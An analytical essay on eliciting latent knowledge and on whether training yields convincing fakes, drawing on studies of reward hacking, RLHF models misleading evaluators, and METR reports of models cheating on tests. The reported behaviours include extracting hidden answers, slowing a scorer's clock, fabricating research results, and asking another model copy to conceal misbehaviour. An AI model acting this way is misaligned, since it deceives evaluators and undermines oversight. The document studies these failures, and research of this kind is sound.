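A more basic objection is that even if training could guarantee that the reporter always answers by connecting human words to the predictor's internal state, it could still connect them in the wrong way. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. The owners' labels can therefore be "true" of the predictor even if "diamond" refers to something that isn't a diamond. *ELK Thought Dump* likewise treats assigning meaning as central to eliciting latent knowledge.

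In the predictor with three variables, the object and feed have six possible combinations, and the trusted labels cover only two of them. A reading of "the diamond is in the room" can assign "yes" or "no" to each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 readings agree with every trusted label.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about neural networks. Researchers sometimes test whether a network implements an algorithm by replacing part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This test requires a map between the network's internal state and the algorithm's variables. The paper shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as necessary.

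They also found such maps in practice. On a task of working out who receives something in a sentence, their maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. A reporter with an unrestricted map could therefore appear to read knowledge that the predictor doesn't have. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stresses that this result depends on placing no constraints on the map.

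Restricting the map helps. For example, Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if maps must be linear, although networks may store some information nonlinearly. They also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that a simple map can reveal something about what a network has learned, even though a complicated one can fit almost anything.

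In the small predictor, requiring the reading to depend on only one variable reduces the sixteen possibilities to three: the object is a diamond, the pedestal isn't empty, or the footage shows a stone. The third gives the same answers as the human simulator but contains no model of a human, so a penalty on modelling people wouldn't remove it.

The argument therefore makes the problem worse for a reporter that can interpret the predictor in any way. A suitable restriction rules out most of the absurd interpretations, but the reporter's answers could still be about either the diamond or its appearance.

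### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would measure how often training produces each kind of reporter. Researchers could train many reporters from different random starting points, using only cases where the evaluator is right, and then test the reporters on cases where the evaluator is predictably wrong but the researchers know the truth. They would also need evidence that the predictor represents the truth in those test cases. Otherwise, they might mistake a reporter that accurately reports the predictor's error for one that simulates the evaluator.

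If nearly all the reporters were honest across different network sizes and kinds of fake, that training would be poorly described as indifferent. If many were simulators, the failure that the theorem says may happen would be common. Even if all of 100 reporters were honest, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Certainty would require a proof about which agents a particular training algorithm selects and a definition of honesty for agents whose concepts differ from ours.

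Friedl and colleagues call for related experiments, including tests on models with deliberately hidden knowledge and studies of whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones. Such tests can use only fakes that the experimenters can recognise, so applying the results to an attack no human understands would still require an assumption about how the reporter generalises.

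## Whether training finds the fakes in practice

Friedl and colleagues' theorem does not show how often training produces convincing fakes. That depends partly on the judge and partly on how common fakes are relative to real successes among the outputs being judged. Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are convincing fakes, and the judge accepts every fake and every real success but rejects everything else. If half of the outputs are real successes, there is one fake for every 50 successes, so about 2% of the accepted outputs are fake. If only 0.1% are real successes, there are ten fakes for every success, so about 91% of the accepted outputs are fake.

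The judge behaves the same way in both cases, but the second task is harder. In general, let f and r be the shares of fakes and real successes among the candidates, and let a_f and a_r be the shares of each that the judge accepts. Then

accepted fakes / accepted successes = (f / r) × (a_f / a_r).

A harder task raises the first factor, and a better judge lowers the second. To bring the rate of fakes back to 2% on the hard task, a judge who still accepts every success could accept only one fake in 500. So a low rate of fakes on tasks a system usually completes is weak evidence about the rate on tasks it almost never completes. The vault's planner chose fakes because they were easier to produce, but here fakes dominate only because real successes are rare.

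Training repeats the selection many times. Suppose each round scales the frequency of each kind of output by the rate at which the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts fakes and successes equally often, their ratio never changes, and training only removes the visible failures. If it accepts 95% of fakes and 90% of successes, fakes grow from one for every 50 successes to about 23% of the two combined after 50 rounds and 82% after 100. If it instead accepts 95% of successes and 90% of fakes, the share of fakes on the hard task falls from 91% to about 4% after 100 rounds. A judge that accepts successes only slightly more often than fakes can therefore greatly reduce the share of fakes, unless training discovers new fakes that it accepts more often.

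### The robot hand

The best-known early example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought human feedback to deep reinforcement learning. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to answer.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post released alongside the paper, explains that the robot hand mentioned earlier fooled its viewers by moving between the camera and the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

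Nobody had asked for a fake or designed the task to encourage one. But this is a single anecdote, with no reported rate of such fakes, and the judges saw only brief clips. The same method also trained a simulated figure to do a backflip, a task where video shows nearly everything that matters, from about 900 comparisons.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues also found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, which predicts people's preferences. This works if the model predicts those preferences wrongly, because people's next comparisons will correct it. It doesn't work for the robot hand, because people looking at the same camera angle will make the same mistake again. The method also allows for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, but this doesn't help with a consistent mistake about depth,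 which won't average out over many comparisons as random errors do.

### Paid evaluators and a disputed result

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of training on human judges directly. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks:

- In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage.
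- In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The evaluators were 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the program on tests of their own.

The researchers got the correct answers to the reading questions from people who had worked without a time limit. They counted a program as correct if it passed every test in the full set, which had 34 tests on average.

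The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. Programs earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests, whose results matched the evaluators' verdicts about as well as those verdicts matched each other. The table shows how human judgments changed after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
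|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase means wrong outputs became more convincing, not more common. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

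The trained models used fabricated statistics and selective quotations to support wrong answers. One evaluator wrote four tests for a program and became certain it was correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the full test set. Wrong programs also became harder to read, which led evaluators to rely more on tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

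When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. They also tried a probe similar to one that had detected deliberately trained sabotage almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but it did little better than chance on their programming model. The probe may have had nothing to detect, because the model may not have internally represented which of its programs were wrong.

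Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the setup caused much of the effect. The human evaluators had the passages, but the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with one particular letter about 98% of the time.

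They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% after training in the original study. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the reading task with the general reward and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, training also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not rerun that experiment. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

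*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that real evaluators can't check long documents in limited time either.

The critique considerably weakens the claim that *ordinary* training produces this effect. In the original reading task, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could improve little except the model's arguments. Once both had the passage, answering correctly was an effective way to get more reward. But the original conditions could easily arise naturally when a task is too hard for both the system and its judge. This would be true of the vault if its owners couldn't follow the plans and the system had no good way to stop the thieves.

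### Cheating on current tests

Recent models have produced many fakes on tests with automatic scoring. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

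| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, an earlier model from Anthropic. An evaluator who looked only at scores would group the cheating attempts with real successes and get an estimate more than twenty times as high.

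The middle estimate is so uncertain because METR had no data on several informative long tasks after discarding the cheating attempts, so the model must have cheated in every attempt on those tasks. This fits the opening calculation, in which fakes predominate as real successes become rare, though a few tasks can't establish a trend.

Some tests go further and use tasks that have no legitimate solution. Every success on such a task is fake, so the only question is how often a model cheats instead of admitting failure. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates, with and without an instruction not to cheat:

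| Impossible tasks | Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less often in all four comparisons, but it still cheated on one in five coding problems after being told not to.

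Rates are much lower where honest success is usually possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These were attempts to finish the user's task, which isn't the same as faking a result, so the figure can't be compared directly with those in the table. Anthropic also found a "surprising number" of cases of the model confidently giving an answer it was unsure about. An owner who relied on such answers would be misled even if the model hadn't tampered with anything.

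False claims of success can go beyond overconfidence. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its system card for GPT-5.6. Someone who reads only the write-up may accept a fabricated result that repeating the experiment would expose.

A correct answer can also be a fake if the goal is to measure ability. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the hidden answers. The rate of unintended solutions of this general kind was 0.24% with a single agent and 0.87% with several agents working together. A grader who sees only the answer can't tell how the model got it, but one who also sees a record of the model's actions can.

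### Fooling a score and fooling a careful judge

METR recognised the cheating because its staff looked at more than the scores. The attempts were convincing fakes if the target was an automatic score, but not if it was the verdict of someone who had read the transcript. The attempts show that training can produce systems that exploit a weak measure, but they are much weaker evidence that it produces fakes nobody can detect.

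AI monitors fall somewhere between an automatic score and a careful judge. To test them, METR assembled MALT, a dataset released in October 2025 that contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. In 103 of these, just under 1%, a model tried unprompted to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. METR warns that this share isn't an estimate of how often models cheat, because researchers found these cases by looking for suspicious scores and keywords. Most of the other transcripts are ordinary runs or runs in which METR told the model to underperform.

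The best monitor caught 87% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs. At those error rates, screening the accepted outputs from the opening calculation would reduce the share of fakes from 2% to about 0.3% on the easy task, but only from 91% to 58% on the hard one. The monitor might also make more errors if training rewarded a system for getting past it.

Some of the monitors' mistakes were basic. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to speed up a program instead slowed the scorer's clock to a thousandth of its normal speed. The monitor gave this run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the model had not interfered with any timers. A person who read that part of the code would have seen the trick, and a comment next to it described what it did. A fake that fools one judge may therefore be obvious to another who has the same information.

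Monitors detected cheating about as well without the model's written reasoning as with it, although few of the cheating transcripts included that reasoning. METR suspects the reasoning made little difference because cheating usually leaves evidence in the code itself. A fabricated observation might not leave such evidence if checking it required equipment the judge didn't have.

Careful judges have found many fakes that had received high scores, but a fake that fooled every judge would be missing from these statistics. The detected rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection. If evaluators detect cheating in 1% of runs, the true rate is a little over 1% when they catch 87% of the cheating, but 10% when they catch a tenth of it. A fall in the detected rate might therefore mean that models are cheating less or that their cheating has become harder to detect.

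METR makes a similar argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's misbehaviour is fairly overt, which METR finds reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become *more* worried that it had learned to evade detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR include attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

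This reassurance covers only tendencies that OpenAI noticed and chose to share. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports making no changes to its conclusions. Catching a model that openly exploits a test doesn't show how often people accept results that are wrong in less obvious ways. Evaluators can learn that only from tasks where someone has established the truth independently of the judges.

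### Training against better and worse judges

An experiment could measure this by training copies of one model against judges of different quality. One judge might have three minutes to check each output, another an hour, and a third an hour plus AI critics like those that helped in the debate experiments. The researchers would know which outputs were correct, but they wouldn't use this information to set rewards or decide when to stop training. They would then measure the share of each judge's accepted outputs that were wrong.

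Wen and colleagues say they did not study evaluators of varying ability. Their comparison with a perfectly accurate reward provides a useful upper limit for judge quality. The dispute over their results suggests also varying whether the model and the judge have the information they need. Researchers could remove parts of the passage and see how much they can remove before training starts to improve the argument instead of the answer.

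Task difficulty would have to vary as well. Otherwise, a good judge on easy tasks and a poor judge on hard ones could lead to opposite conclusions about the same training method. For each level of difficulty, the researchers could first let the judges select from many outputs of the untrained model, to measure how large a share of accepted outputs would be fakes through selection alone. If fakes made up a larger share of the trained model's accepted outputs, training would have made them more common or more convincing relative to real successes.

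Researchers would also need to continue training well past the point where the judges' approval stops rising quickly. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, accuracy without a critic fell as rewards kept rising, so a short run could have made the judge look better than it was. The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of outputs. If 20 of 1,000 accepted outputs are fake, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. Measuring how much the share varies between training runs would require repeating the training.

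If better judges sharply reduced the share of fakes, and it stayed low on hard tasks as training continued, owners could treat the shared group as mostly harmless under those conditions and decide how much checking was worthwhile. If the share fell at first but rose again with further training, better judges would only delay the problem. Even if hardly any fakes passed an hour of checking, most accepted outputs on the hardest tasks could still be fake if real successes there were rare enough.
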